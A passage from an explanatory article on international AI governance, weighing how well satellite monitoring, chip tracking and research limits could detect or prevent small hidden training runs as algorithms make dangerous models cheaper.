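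The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single public analysis of satellite images, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but the true limit would have to be lower by a factor of about 20 to expose R1-Zero's 512 chips, and by about 600 to expose SA-SWE-32B's 16.

Barnett argues that this problem gets worse with time because better algorithms keep lowering the compute a dangerous model needs. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and the monitoring would become more intrusive.

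Barnett also thinks governments could lose the ability to restrict AI without noticing, because nobody knows in advance which model will be dangerous or how many untracked chips are too many. Some losses are also nearly permanent. A government can repair a broken monitoring system, but it can't make people forget a better algorithm, and no one knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips and building monitoring tools before they decide whether to restrict AI.

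### Can chip tracking and research limits compensate?

The main reply is that governments can combine chip tracking, which would keep new hardware out of hidden sites, with limits on research, which would make the amount of hardware needed for a violation fall more slowly.

Chip tracking is the more practical half. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, one makes nearly all advanced logic chips, and three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, so those older chips would matter less over time.

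Limits on research would have far greater downsides. The draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and countries could not fund, teach or publish research in the banned categories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, risk leaks of sensitive information and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, though they think the current path carries a greater risk of such abuse.

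The limits would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could continue in secret. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that controls on people would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Combining chip tracking with research limits could still delay large training runs by years. It would delay small agentic runs much less, because the starting models, training methods and task collections are already public. Research limits might stop such runs from getting even smaller, but they can't undo what developers have published. Chip tracking would have to cover the small clusters that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored.
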